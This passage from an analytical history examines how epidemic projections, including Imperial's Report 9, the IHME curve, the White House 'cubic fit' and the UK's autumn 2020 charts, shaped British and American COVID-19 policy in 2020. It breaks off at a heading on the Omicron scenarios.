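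Ferguson concluded that "there is no other way" if the government wanted to stay within the NHS's limits. He was still advising on how to achieve a goal rather than which goal to choose, but he could now work backwards from that limit to the measures needed.

Whitty and Vallance recommended milder measures to Cummings at 11:12. They wanted household quarantine and protection of the elderly as soon as practical, and immediate encouragement for everyone to work from home and see fewer people. If these steps did not seem to be working, they proposed closing venues, cutting contacts by three quarters and, last of all, closing schools. They warned that the first steps would probably not be enough. They also noted that the models overestimated deaths if a very large share of infections were mild or symptomless.

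Early that afternoon Ferguson wrote again that a change of policy was inevitable and better made now, although the cure "may end up being worse than the disease". Edmunds argued that unreliable data were a reason to tighten measures faster, whereas officials often respond to poor data by waiting for better. His reasoning makes sense when an epidemic may be further along than it looks, because waiting then does more harm than one would expect from the figures.

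Johnson met officials at four o'clock to go through the data and at five to discuss measures. Vallance says he called for an urgent lockdown and later heard that the health department and the Cabinet Office were "incandescent" with him. The lockdown call he describes goes further than his written advice that morning, though Ferguson, Edmunds and Farrar had all pressed for urgency since then.

The measures listed in the meeting's decisions were all voluntary. If anyone in a household had symptoms, everyone in it should stay home. The public should work from home and avoid pubs, restaurants, theatres and visits to friends. People over 70 should follow this advice more strictly, about 1.4 million people with serious health conditions should be shielded, and large gatherings should not go ahead. Vallance felt that evening that the government had decided on a lockdown. The listed decisions fell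 slightly short of one, because ministers had left schools open and had not agreed to enforce anything.

### The announcement and the report on 16 March

On Monday morning Ferguson sent a draft of Report 9 to Vallance and the SPI-M modellers. SAGE met at one o'clock and advised more social distancing as soon as possible. It said it had changed its advice because of accumulating data, including figures on critical care capacity. It also agreed to base its recommendations on what the NHS needed and what the models showed, rather than on the limited evidence about whether people would comply.

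At COBR that afternoon, ministers heard of 35 confirmed deaths, 20 more not yet announced, and 55 patients in intensive care. They approved the package from the day before, and Johnson announced it at the evening press conference. Imperial released Report 9 at 5pm. The public learned of a frightening projection and a new policy within hours, and could easily assume that the projection had led to the policy.

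### From advice to a legal lockdown

The next week's arguments were largely about London. On 18 March Whitty wrote to Johnson and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, that COVID-19 patients occupied over 100 of the city's 800 intensive care beds. Their number was doubling every five to six days, so if Monday's measures had no effect, the beds would fill after three doublings, in about 15 days. With the four-day doubling time that Ferguson favoured, they would fill in about 12.

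Reliable evidence on whether the measures were working would take two to three weeks, and hospitals would run out of beds at about the same time. Whitty told Johnson that he did not yet have the data for a fully informed decision, but that figures on how far people were following the advice would come sooner. Warner thought the government should not wait. In emails on 18 and 19 March he argued that by the time the data showed the measures were too weak, it would be too late to avoid Italy's situation. He said officials should therefore ask what evidence they could get by the next day that would justify *not* acting.

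Warner's argument is strong if a government can quickly lift a lockdown that proves unnecessary, since it cannot undo a collapse of its hospitals. The argument is weaker if lockdowns are hard to end or do lasting harm. Whitty had reason to worry about both, but on 19 March he also told Number 10 officials that London would easily exceed its intensive care capacity, even if the existing measures and school closures brought R below 1. He said they should do so if at least 75% of people complied.

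By then ministers had decided to close schools, which Whitty and Vallance had wanted to leave until last. On 18 March SAGE advised closing them nationally to protect intensive care. Vallance told COBR that this might reduce cases by 10 to 15%, enough to bring demand below the threshold. He describes the decision as finely balanced, because grandparents might look after the children and many NHS staff would have to stay at home. The government announced the closure that evening.

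On the same day, Cummings reported that people in focus groups found the "soft" distancing advice confusing, and Vallance answered that the government might have to "go harder". Two days later COBR closed pubs, restaurants, gyms and other leisure venues across the UK. The government still aimed to cut contacts outside the household by 75%, but early data on compliance were mixed. Vallance says he argued on 16 and 19 March for locking down at least London, and recalls that the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, opposed doing more there.

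Disagreement over the numbers continued on Saturday 21 March, when Vallance told ministers that the doubling time was slightly under five days and that London's intensive care would be overwhelmed in 15 days, or nine in the worst case. Someone at the meeting said that the figures were wrong and that deaths and intensive care cases were not doubling that fast. Whitty said that the intensive care data alone did not justify changing the previous day's decisions.

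That night Ferguson warned Whitty and Vallance that London's intensive care units might be full in less than two weeks, and that the government might have to close all shops except designated ones within 24 to 48 hours. On Sunday the SPI-M modellers were "of one mind" that the whole country needed further measures immediately. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote privately to Johnson that many people were ignoring the advice or did not understand it. Ministers also heard an estimate, based on the number of deaths, that 3,500 patients needed intensive care and that the NHS would not be able to cope.

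Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of Monday 23 March to a television audience of 27 million. France had moved much faster, with its lockdown taking effect on 17 March, the day after its scientific council recommended one. Britain was slower partly because it had no plan ready, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised in November 2025. Hallett found that by 23 March the four governments no longer had any real choice, and that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England. Vallance now thinks that the voluntary advice of 16 March had probably already reduced contacts enough to bring R down, but nobody could have been confident of that at the time, for the reason Warner gave.

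### Whether Report 9 changed the policy

Newspapers and websites focused on Report 9 when they covered the change of strategy. BuzzFeed, for example, reported that the UK had realised only "in the last few days" that mitigation would not work. That phrase comes from Report 9, which dates the realisation to before its own publication. The government had received earlier versions of the same modelling over the previous two weeks.

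| Date | Projection | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hospital demand and deaths under mitigation, from Imperial and LSHTM | SAGE |
| 10 March | Imperial paper on when to start mitigation | Warner, after SAGE had discussed the work |
| 14 March | Whiteboard graphs based partly on Imperial's figures | Johnson and his aides |
| 14 March | Imperial slides on mitigation and suppression | Vallance's office and, Ferguson believes, ministers the next day |
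| 15 March | Ferguson's estimate of the measures needed to stay within NHS capacity | Vallance, Whitty and Warner |
| 16 March, morning | Draft of Report 9 | Vallance, SPI-M and SAGE |
| 16 March, 5pm | Report 9 | The public |

The published report cannot have caused the decisions of 14 and 15 March. Ferguson and Vallance both say that it did not, and Vallance says it confirmed a view he already held. Both have reasons to play down its influence. Ferguson believes that scientists should not decide policy, and Vallance might prefer to show that the official advisory system worked without help from press coverage. But the emails and the list of decisions from 15 March support their accounts.

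Report 9 could still have affected the second step. Vallance thinks its wide coverage may have made it influential, and it may have prepared the public for a lockdown. The minutes that the inquiry collected on pressure on the NHS show little sign of this. They cover intensive care beds, doubling times and compliance, and do not mention the report.

The unpublished projections are a much more likely cause of the change in strategy. Warner took their estimates of hospital demand to Johnson, and Vallance learned from them which measures would be enough. Without them, the NHS would have had no patient numbers to refer to in its answer on 13 March. But SAGE had seen projections of overwhelmed hospitals on 3 March, and the government kept to mitigation for another ten days, so something else must have changed.

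### What else changed in those days

The best-supported explanation for the change is the capacity threshold. Ferguson wrote to Warner on 15 March that his own point was the same as earlier in the week, but that NHS England had become "more definitive" about how far it was from coping. SAGE's minutes and Report 9 also cite the new certainty about capacity. A projection of 60,000 patients in intensive care is harder to accept once the people running the hospitals have said they cannot treat that many.

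Vallance denies that the government's objective changed. He says the aim was always to flatten the curve enough for the NHS to cope, and the government then found that this required suppression. His reasoning makes sense given how low the capacity line was, but it makes the earlier advice look more consistent than it was. On 12 March he had still called complete suppression impossible and likely to backfire. According to BBC News, he has since admitted that scientists were "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

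Ferguson says the other main cause was new hospital data, which suggested that the epidemic was well ahead of earlier estimates. The timing of these data fits the lockdown better than it fits the first change of strategy, because the first figures from the two new hospital reporting systems reached his team only on 16 March. On Saturday 14 March, Vallance still could not find out how many COVID-19 patients were in intensive care, and over that weekend the advisers were mainly reacting to the discovery that their data were late and incomplete. Discussions of London then focused mainly on better hospital figures.

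Italy's example made both the danger and a national lockdown easier to imagine. On 13 March Cummings proposed discussing a plan that went up to "full lock down if necessary" in time to prevent an Italian-style collapse. Vallance says that nobody in Europe or North America had contemplated a compulsory national lockdown before the pandemic, and that it became an option as Italy and others tightened their rules. But Italy's example alone had not persuaded the British government. Vallance argued against suppression at COBR on 12 March, two days after Italy locked down nationally.

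There is less evidence that public pressure caused the change. Ferguson recalls growing demands in the week of 9 March for the government to publish its modelling, which helps explain why his team wrote Report 9 but not why ministers changed their minds. Khan's letter and the focus groups came later and concerned whether voluntary advice was working.

The remaining possible explanation is that Johnson had officials with him who could explain the models. Warner, a physicist by training, says that Number 10 had no analysts when he joined in December 2019. He knows of no meeting at which anyone had asked Johnson to choose between mitigation and suppression before officials showed him that choice on the whiteboard. However, much of this account comes from the people who persuaded Johnson. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry catalogues the surviving picture of Friday's board as *Image from Dominic Cummings’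 Twitter feed*, and Cummings later fell out bitterly with Johnson. BBC News reported that Cummings has also attacked the inquiry for failing to get statements from "crucial people". Warner is more careful, and warns that his notes are incomplete and that Number 10 could not recover some of his emails.

Johnson told the inquiry that his views changed with the scientific evidence. His account is plausible for that weekend, though it also shifts some responsibility for earlier delays to his advisers. He heard the case for faster action from Vallance, Whitty and Warner, and Vallance was pressing for stricter measures by Sunday morning after a night of emails from the modellers. The whiteboard may have brought Johnson's agreement forward by a day or so, which matters when infections double every four days. But the government would probably have abandoned mitigation that week without it. The change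 seems less likely if NHS England had said on 13 March that it could cope.

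## Projections in the White House, February to May 2020

The US government, like the British one, had alarming projections by late February. It changed course twice in March 2020. On the 16th it issued guidelines for 15 days, and on the 29th President Trump extended them, giving up on reopening by Easter. Advisers used charts to argue for both decisions. By May, people in the White House were using charts to argue for lifting restrictions.

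### Warnings in January and February

On 29 January Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wrote a memo arguing for a ban on travel from China. Its worst case was more than half a million American deaths. A second memo, on 23 February, asked for money for treatments and protective equipment and warned that the virus might infect up to 100 million Americans and kill a million or more.

Trump announced restrictions on travel from China two days after the first memo, though health officials had also come to support them. The request for equipment had less effect. Deborah Birx, a physician who had run the government's global AIDS programme, became the task force's coordinator on 2 March. In *Interview of Deborah Birx* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2021), she recalls finding that most orders for masks, gowns and gloves were for delivery in June. Officials had also sent out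 half the national stockpile in equal shares per head, regardless of where the virus was spreading. Navarro was an economist known for his hostility to trade with China, so colleagues had a reason to discount what he wrote about an epidemic in China.

Government doctors warned about the outbreak in private emails, which became public in April. Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote on 28 January that the projected size of the outbreak already seemed hard to believe. By late February, Mecher and others on the email chain thought people without symptoms were spreading the virus and that the country should prepare to close schools and cancel gatherings. One of them, Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of preparedness, planned to take this advice to Trump.

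In February, the CDC discussed four scenarios of its own with outside experts, in which between 200,000 and 1.7 million Americans would die. The public learned of them only on 13 March, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump and the Coronavirus Death Projections*.

On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that the virus would certainly spread within the United States and that only the timing was in doubt. She said people should prepare for severe disruption to their daily lives. Her warning, which included no projected death toll, had a larger immediate effect than any of the memos. Share prices fell sharply, and CNN later reported that Trump was furious because he thought her assessment too fatalistic. The next day he put Vice President Pence in charge of the response and told the public that the number of cases would soon be close to zero.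 Kadlec's group never gave its planned presentation. The CDC stopped its regular briefings for more than three months after 9 March, and Birx told the House subcommittee that she did not know why.

The White House therefore heard warnings with and without numbers in February, and it recommended no community-wide measures in response to either. Navarro's figure of a million deaths was about half the figure that supposedly changed minds in March.

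### How the 15-day guidelines came about

Birx arrived believing that the virus was already widespread and that the government was wrong to look for it by tracking people with symptoms, as it does for influenza. She had seen signs in the outbreak on the cruise ship Diamond Princess that many infected people never felt ill. She recalled that American laboratories were running about a thousand tests a day, when she wanted millions.

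Without good American data, Birx argued from European data. When the task force discussed travel from Europe in early March, she compared Europe's case numbers with those that had led to the restrictions on China. Europe had already passed that level, so she said it should be treated the same way for consistency. The task force agreed. Trump announced the restrictions on 11 March, after a long meeting at which some people argued against them. Birx never saw a model of what acting a week earlier would have achieved.

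Broader measures first appeared on the task force's surviving agendas on 10 March. Italy had just locked down nationwide, and Birx judged that the United States was about ten days behind it. She describes the next "four or five days", to about 14 March, as the critical ones. The group combined what other countries were doing, what models showed about measures such as school closures, and her estimate of where the American epidemic was heading. She says nobody in the White House opposed the resulting guidelines.

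Trump announced the guidelines on Monday 16 March. They asked people to work from home, avoid restaurants, bars and unnecessary travel, and not gather in groups of more than ten. The CDC had recommended a limit of 50 the day before. Birx thought that 50 people indoors would certainly spread the virus, while a group of ten would usually come from one or two households.

The planners chose 15 days by adding one day to the CDC's longest estimate of the time an infection took to pass from one person to the next, which was 14 days. They did not use a projection. They reasoned that everyone infected at the start would have stopped spreading the virus by the end. But that would stop the epidemic only if those people infected almost nobody in the meantime, including the people they lived with. Ferguson and colleagues had modelled measures lasting months. Because hospital admissions lag behind infections,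 the guidelines would expire just as hospitals began to see their effect.

### What Report 9 contributed

On 16 March, reporters asked what had changed the task force's thinking, and Birx credited new information from a British model. The New York Times article *White House Takes New Line After Dire Report on Death Toll* (2020) reported that Ferguson's group had shared its projections with the task force about a week earlier and had sent an early copy of Report 9 over the weekend. So the projections arrived at about the start of Birx's critical week. British officials also had the numbers before the public did.

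Birx's summary of the model was partly wrong. She said the most important measure was for a whole household to quarantine for 14 days if one member became infected, because this "stops 100 percent of the transmission outside of the household". Report 9 had assumed that quarantine would cut these households' contacts in the community by less than 40% on average, and in its suppression results, closing schools saved far more lives than household quarantine did. The task force seems to have taken from the report a general case for strong measures but a less exact idea of which ones worked.

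American officials also told reporters that week that the report had influenced the White House, according to a news digest by the health policy organisation KFF. The article it quotes wrongly says that the report triggered the change of policy in Britain, so its account of the American side needs some caution. In 2021 Birx gave most of the credit to data from Europe, particularly Italy, and said that Fauci does not like models. Both accounts could be true if the model showed how bad the epidemic could become and Italy made that believable. But nobody has shown that the task force would have recommended anything different without Report 9.

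The guidelines were also less of a turning point than the British decisions of the same week, because they were voluntary and most closure powers lay with governors and local officials. Some officials had already used those powers. Ohio's governor, for example, announced on 12 March that all the state's schools would close. Birx saw the guidelines as giving states "blanket permission" to act. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order three days after the guidelines.

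### Why Trump gave up Easter

On 24 March, eight days into the guidelines, Trump said he would love to have the country open again by Easter, 12 April. He pointed out that influenza kills an average of 37,000 Americans a year and "we don't turn the country off". Report 9's projection of 2.2 million American deaths had been public for over a week.

Confusion about that projection may have helped his case. Ferguson told a British parliamentary committee on 25 March that deaths in the UK might stay below 20,000 now that the country had locked down. At a White House briefing the next day, Birx said that the Imperial team had cut its estimate from half a million to 20,000 and that her group was looking into the change. She was comparing an estimate for an epidemic with no measures to one for an epidemic under lockdown. Treating the second as a correction made the original warning look like a mistake,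 just as Birx was preparing to rely on it.

She was already gathering evidence for an extension. American data had improved since the middle of the month, when, as she put it, "we had cartoons". Manufacturers of testing machines were sending her results from individual hospitals, and about half the tests in New York City's hospitals were positive. Deaths in the city were rising almost exactly as fast as they had in Italy. Her team scaled that rise to the populations of other American cities. She also showed New York's curve alongside New Jersey's, because in her experience people everywhere believe they are special and an epidemic will affect them differently.

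The doctors on the task force agreed that the country needed at least 30 more days. Some preferred to ask for 15 and then another 15, but Birx thought that would understate the danger.

On the weekend of 28 and 29 March, Birx and Fauci took their charts to the Oval Office. The Associated Press article *How dire projections, grim images dashed Trump’s Easter plan* (2020) describes them spreading the charts on the president's desk. The projections were for 100,000 to 200,000 deaths if the country kept its restrictions, and one model projected over 2 million deaths without restrictions. Fauci said that Trump looked at the data, understood it at once, shook his head and said "I guess we got to do it". CNN reported that new aides were often advised to bring Trump visual aids, and that the doctors had enlarged these charts and printed them in colour. On Sunday Trump extended the guidelines to 30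 April. He presented the figure of 2.2 million deaths as the result of a study he had received that day.

This is the best evidence from either country that charts helped to change a leader's mind. It comes largely from Fauci and Birx, who made the case, but Trump also said publicly that they had been right. The number cannot fully explain the change, though, because it was the same on 24 March as on 29 March.

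Several other things had changed in those five days. The Washington Times (2020) reported on 26 March that American deaths had doubled in four days to over 1,000. Television news showed body bags and refrigerated trucks at Elmhurst Hospital in Queens, near where Trump grew up, and he said he had seen things there that he had never seen before. Aides told the Associated Press that he reacted as he had in 2017 to pictures of dead Syrian children, after which he ordered an air strike. He also spoke of a friend in a coma. Newspapers reported that his political advisers had shown him polls in which most voters preferred to keep the restrictions rather than reopen too early.

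The economic argument had also shifted toward waiting. Some advisers still wanted to reopen, and Stephen Moore, a former adviser, suggested starting in states with few infections, such as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. But others persuaded Trump that reopening and then having to close again would cost more than waiting.

These influences can't be separated, and they probably strengthened one another. Pictures of one overwhelmed hospital may have made a projection of 100,000 deaths easier to believe, and the projection gave a reason to expect the same in other cities. Trump was also giving up less than it seemed, because by the end of March about three quarters of Americans were under state or local stay-at-home orders that he had no clear power to lift.

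### The charts of 31 March

Two days later the White House showed the public its projections of 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths with the guidelines in place and 1.5 to 2.2 million with no measures.

The main chart put these totals next to a tall curve and a low one, in another version of "flatten the curve". Birx told the House subcommittee that the picture came from the CDC's website or a similar public source, and she called it a cartoon. Unlike the totals, the shapes of the curves were not projections.

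The totals came from 12 to 14 modelling groups, some of them European. Birx's data team had brought the groups together for more than a day to compare their assumptions and weaknesses. The width of the lower range mostly reflected uncertainty about how many large cities would follow New York's course. None of this was clear to the audience. CNN reported on 2 April that the data behind the projections remained unknown, and Aizenman (2020) complained in *5 Key Facts the White House Isn't Saying about Their COVID-19 Projections* that officials had left out important assumptions.

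Another chart came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. It showed daily deaths peaking at about 2,200 on 15 April and total deaths reaching about 84,000 by early August, which was below the White House's own range. Birx had suggested that the IHME and government experts held similar views. She later said that the IHME was only one of the groups, and that she had used its graphic because no other group had one ready.

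The public could not easily tell whether the range was a forecast, a target or a warning. On 30 March, Birx said there could be up to 200,000 deaths "if we do things almost perfectly" (KFF, *White House Using Statistical Models To Predict COVID-19 Impact In U.S*). The next day, when the top of the range was 240,000, she said "We really believe we can do a lot better than that" (Associated Press, *Trump warns of 'rough' times ahead with new projected pandemic death toll*, 2020).

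On 2 April Trump used the higher figure to defend his decision, saying that 2.2 million people would otherwise have died, "whether it's true or almost true or maybe not true enough". The figure helped his case even if it was inaccurate, because almost any death toll would look like a success compared with 2.2 million.

### The IHME's bell curve

The IHME built its model to help hospitals plan for beds and ventilators. The original version did not simulate people infecting one another. It fitted a curve to reported deaths and extended that curve into the future. Total deaths up to day t followed an S-shaped function:

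D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final number of deaths, β is the day when daily deaths peak, α sets how steep the curve is, and erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve in statistics. The slope of D gives daily deaths, which follow a bell curve proportional to exp(−α²(t − β)²).

The growth rate of daily deaths on this curve is −2α²(t − β), which falls in a straight line, reaches zero at the peak and keeps falling. The choice of curve therefore guarantees that projected deaths decline as fast as they rose, and that there is only one wave, which ends.

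It also makes the total very sensitive to the date of the peak. If N people die today, daily deaths are growing at rate g, and the peak is τ days away, then N × exp(gτ/2) people will die on the day of the peak. Suppose that 300 people die today and that daily deaths are doubling every four days, roughly the American situation in late March:

| Days until the peak | Deaths on the peak day | Total deaths |
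|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,700 | 46,000 |
| 25 | 2,600 | 79,000 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 133,000 |

All three curves start with the same number of deaths and the same growth rate. Early death counts are too irregular to show which curve is right, so the IHME had to estimate the timing of the peak from places that had already passed it. At first the only such place was Wuhan, which had locked down much more strictly than any American city. The IHME also assumed that states without strong distancing measures would adopt them within a week, and that all states would keep them until the wave was over.

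The institute's estimate of American deaths by early August fell from 84,000 on 31 March to about 60,000 on 8 April, partly because regions of Italy and Spain had passed their peaks by then, which gave the model more examples of a peak. The estimate rose to about 74,000 in late April and to 134,000 on 4 May. Actual deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April, more than three months before the forecast period ended.

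Much of the error came from the falling side of the bell curve. With a peak 25 days away, the curve in the table falls below one death a day within 50 days of the peak. In early June, about 50 days after the real peak, several hundred Americans were still dying of COVID-19 each day. Restrictions had stopped the epidemic from growing but had not brought R far enough below 1 for deaths to fall as fast as they had risen.

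The jump on 4 May had a different cause. The institute added a model of transmission, which could account for people moving around more as states reopened. The earlier version could not project what would happen if the measures ended, which was the most important question by then. Report 9 had projected that infections would return. The IHME chart that Birx showed the country on 31 March fell to almost nothing by summer, which would have made that question seem unnecessary.

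Fitting a curve was quick and needed little data, so it was still a reasonable way to estimate how many ventilators a hospital would need in two weeks, though a poor basis for deciding when to reopen a country. But in April Trump began to use the lower estimates in his speeches, saying that the country was heading for 50,000 or 60,000 deaths, well below the range he had announced a few weeks before.

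### Reopening and the cubic fit

On 13 April Trump said his authority over reopening was "total". Three days later he told the governors they would make their own decisions, and the White House published criteria for reopening in phases. States were supposed to wait for a sustained fall in cases before each phase and to go back if cases rose. Birx had written the criteria, drawing on three published proposals, and her team estimated that most states would need until August to complete all the phases.

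The governors had asked for these criteria, which were based on epidemic curves, so Birx expected them to comply. But the federal government had no power to make them do so. Georgia began to reopen in late April, and other states soon followed without meeting the criteria. Trump criticised Georgia for moving too fast, but the day after the criteria came out, he had called on Twitter for several states to be "liberated".

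Two new graphs appeared in the first week of May. One, from an internal government document that the press published on 4 May, projected about 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June, nearly twice the number at the time. The White House said that its task force had not reviewed the document, and the epidemiologist whose work it used said the projections were unfinished.

The other graph came from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which posted it on Twitter on 5 May. It showed daily deaths so far, several of the IHME's curves and a dotted line labelled "cubic fit", which dropped to zero in mid-May. Kevin Hassett, an economist who had returned to the White House to advise on the pandemic, had worked on the analysis. Newspapers had reported a few days earlier that some of Trump's aides took the analysis as a sign that deaths would soon end and thought it strengthened the case for reopening.

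A cubic fit is the curve y = a + bt + ct² + dt³ that passes closest to the data. Its four coefficients do not represent infection, immunity or distancing. Within the range of the data, such a curve can smooth out irregularities such as the weekend drop in reported deaths. Beyond that range, the t³ term dominates and the curve rises or falls steeply. Daily deaths had risen in March, peaked in April and started to fall, so the fitted curve was falling when the data ended and continued to fall afterwards.

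The council described the line as a way to visualise the data, and Hassett denied that it was a forecast. But readers will take a line that continues past the last data point as a forecast, and the data did not support that part. The line showed deaths reaching zero in mid-May, when well over 1,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day.

The projection of 3,000 deaths a day was also wrong, since by 1 June the number was about a third of that. Supporters and opponents of restrictions could each have found an official-looking graph that week to back their position, but neither graph was a good guide to the next month. The cubic fit was less defensible because it could only have been right by luck, whereas a transmission model can be wrong because people don't behave as it assumes.

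By then, Birx had lost much of her access to the president. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Deborah Birx, Volume II* (2021), she says she used data and graphics with Trump only in March and the first week of April. In those months, Scott Atlas, a Stanford radiologist who joined the White House that summer, was already emailing a senior health official to argue that the guidelines were irrational lockdowns.

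In January 2021 Birx told CBS News that she had seen Trump present graphs she had never made, and that someone must have been giving him a parallel set of data. She did not say this began in May, and she had reason to distance herself from the administration's record. But her complaint fits what happened with the cubic fit. In Britain, a projection normally had to pass through SPI-M-O and SAGE before it reached the prime minister. Birx had done something similar in March by making a dozen modelling groups compare their work, but the president's other advisers did not have to submit their graphs to anyone before showing them to him.

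## Projection charts in the UK from September 2020 to December 2021

When infections rose again in the autumn of 2020, Britain had the same prime minister, chief scientific adviser and modelling committees as in the first wave. This makes the period a useful test of whether alarming projections reliably move governments. Over the next 15 months, ministers rejected a short lockdown, ordered a four-week one, and then decided against tightening the rules for a new variant.

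### Fifty thousand cases a day

At the *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* on 21 September 2020, Vallance and Whitty (2020) showed the public a bar chart of the UK's reported cases. It started at about 3,000 a day in mid-September and showed that if cases doubled every seven days, four doublings would bring them to nearly 50,000 a day by mid-October. Vallance expected that many cases to lead to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. He said twice that the chart was not a prediction, and called continued doubling "quite a big if". He also took viewers through the doublings one at a time, much as Lammers and colleagues had done with the participants in their experiment.

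Vallance told the public that the doubling time was roughly seven days, which was at the fast end of what SAGE believed. *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), from four days before the briefing, gives an estimate of 10 to 20 days, though SAGE expected the true growth to be faster because schools had just reopened. According to *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), from the day of the briefing, the doubling time "could currently be as short as 7 days". Over four weeks, 3,000 cases a day become 48,000 with a doubling time of seven days, 21,000 with ten and 8,000 with twenty.

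Dent (2020), in *Improving Covid-19 Data and Evidence Communication*, points out that confirmed cases on 13 October were only about a third of the number on the chart. That implies a doubling time of nearly 12 days, inside SAGE's earlier range. Vallance nevertheless told MPs in November that the numbers were "just about exactly where we ended up". Dent suggests that total infections, including those that tests missed, may have reached 50,000 a day by then, but the chart had plotted confirmed cases.

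England and Wales registered 1,397 deaths in the week to 30 October, or about 200 a day, two weeks earlier than Vallance had suggested, as the microbiologist Simon Clarke noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered in England* (2020). The chart's figures for cases were far too high, but the warning about deaths was, if anything, too mild.

Dent's main complaint is that people will take a single scenario for a prediction, whatever the speaker says. He would have shown an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one. Vallance had made the misreading more likely by saying that the epidemic was growing at the pace shown on the chart.

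### The short lockdown that ministers turned down

SAGE's shortlist of measures that day began with a "circuit-breaker", a lockdown of about two weeks. It also included closing all bars and restaurants, banning contact between households indoors and moving university teaching online. SAGE thought no single measure was likely to bring R below 1 and said that the evidence on individual measures was generally weak.

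A circuit-breaker delays the epidemic. Suppose infections are doubling every two weeks and a two-week lockdown halves them instead. When the lockdown ends, there are a quarter as many infections as there would have been without it, and they need two doublings, or four weeks, to reach that higher level. Unless something else has changed by then, ministers face the same choice again.

Johnson had heard the case for a circuit-breaker on 20 September, the day before the public saw the chart. Angela McLean told the inquiry that she did not remember him "saying anything" in response, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. The government instead made pubs and restaurants close at 10pm from 24 September. BBC News reported that SAGE had expected curfews to have only a marginal impact. On the day the curfew began, SAGE warned that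 infections and hospital admissions might exceed the reasonable worst case unless the new measures soon brought R below 1, according to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The label "worst case" may have reassured officials in March, but in September the government still refused a circuit-breaker after this warning.

Hallett, in *Statement from the Chair*, concludes that a circuit-breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and "might conceivably" have avoided it. Her caution is appropriate, because Wales imposed a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October and still had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations from August to December. Hallett attributes this to failed local restrictions and to lifting measures too quickly, and thinks the firebreak came too late. Scotland avoided a nationwide autumn lockdown by imposing strict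 local measures early. A circuit-breaker in England would probably have helped, but how much would have depended on what ministers did with the four weeks.

### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October Johnson announced a four-week lockdown for England, to begin on 5 November. At the same press conference Vallance showed four curves of projected daily deaths in England over the winter, assuming no change in policy or behaviour. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, passed 4,000 a day. The other three peaked at slightly more than half that level or lower, but still well above the spring peak of almost 1,000.

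The curves were early work towards a new reasonable worst case. Ferguson said in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown at the Downing Street* press conference that they were meant to be pessimistic, assuming an R of 1.3 to 1.5 and almost no benefit from the "tiers", England's new system of local restrictions. The modellers drew up the 4,000 scenario on 9 October, according to Reaction's *What’s all the fuss about?*, five days before most of the tiers took effect.

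A three-week-old projection can be checked against three weeks of data. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the values for 1 November off the published curves:

| Model | Projected deaths on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
| Imperial | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| Warwick | 234 |
| Recorded average | just over 200 |

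Two of the four projections were close. The outlier made the headlines, though the Cambridge group that produced it had since lowered its estimates. On 12 October the group's regular update projected 588 deaths for 30 October. By 28 October it projected 241 for 5 November. The BBC article *Covid* reported that the lower estimate existed before the press conference and that Vallance and Whitty had reportedly used the old graph in the meetings where the government chose a lockdown.

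MPs questioned both men on 3 November, in a hearing published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Vallance said he had described the curves as scenarios and had asked people to concentrate on SPI-M's six-week projections, which combined the work of several groups. The four winter curves had not gone through that process. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, replied that if you show a graph with 4,000 deaths a day, most people will take away that number. Jeremy Hunt, who chaired the health committee, noted that one slide showed deaths at two to four times their spring peak, while the next showed hospital admissions only about 25% above theirs. Vallance apologised if this was confusing.

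The six-week slides also had a fault, and these were the ones the government corrected. AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020) reported that the government cut the top of the range for 8 December from nearly 9,000 hospital admissions a day to just over 6,000, and from more than 1,400 deaths a day to about 1,000. The central projections, just over 4,000 admissions and just under 800 deaths, did not change. Dent thinks someone should have caught the error before the slides were shown, because the top of the original range for deaths was already twice the bottom on the first day after the recorded data ended. People soon confused the two problems. Hansard's *Monday 9th November 2020* (2020) records Lord Lamont asking in the House of Lords why the government had modified the 4,000 graph, although the reissued slides were the six-week ones.

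The UK Statistics Authority criticised the lack of transparency more than the calculations. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020), its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected that the sources for the slides appeared three days late, and that Johnson had cited a reasonable worst case whose data and assumptions nobody outside government could see. Humpherson (2020), who ran the office, wrote to Vallance that such gaps had the "potential to confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics". In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) replied that SAGE had published over 400 items, but that his office did not own all the data and could not always release them promptly; the reasonable worst case, for example, belonged to a secretariat in the Cabinet Office.

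Hospital figures were enough to make the case for the lockdown without the 4,000 curve. Whitty told the committee that much of his advice relied on what had already happened, and nobody had to apologise for the few figures he gave. English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, over 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. Ferguson put the doubling time of admissions at 17 days. If patient numbers grew at the same rate, they would reach the spring peak of about 19,000 around 20 November, almost exactly when the NHS's slide projected they would pass it.

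Because England locked down, the winter scenarios could not be fairly tested. UK deaths passed 1,200 a day in January 2021, partly because of Alpha, a more transmissible variant that the October models had not included. The daily toll was higher than in the spring but far below 4,000.

### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

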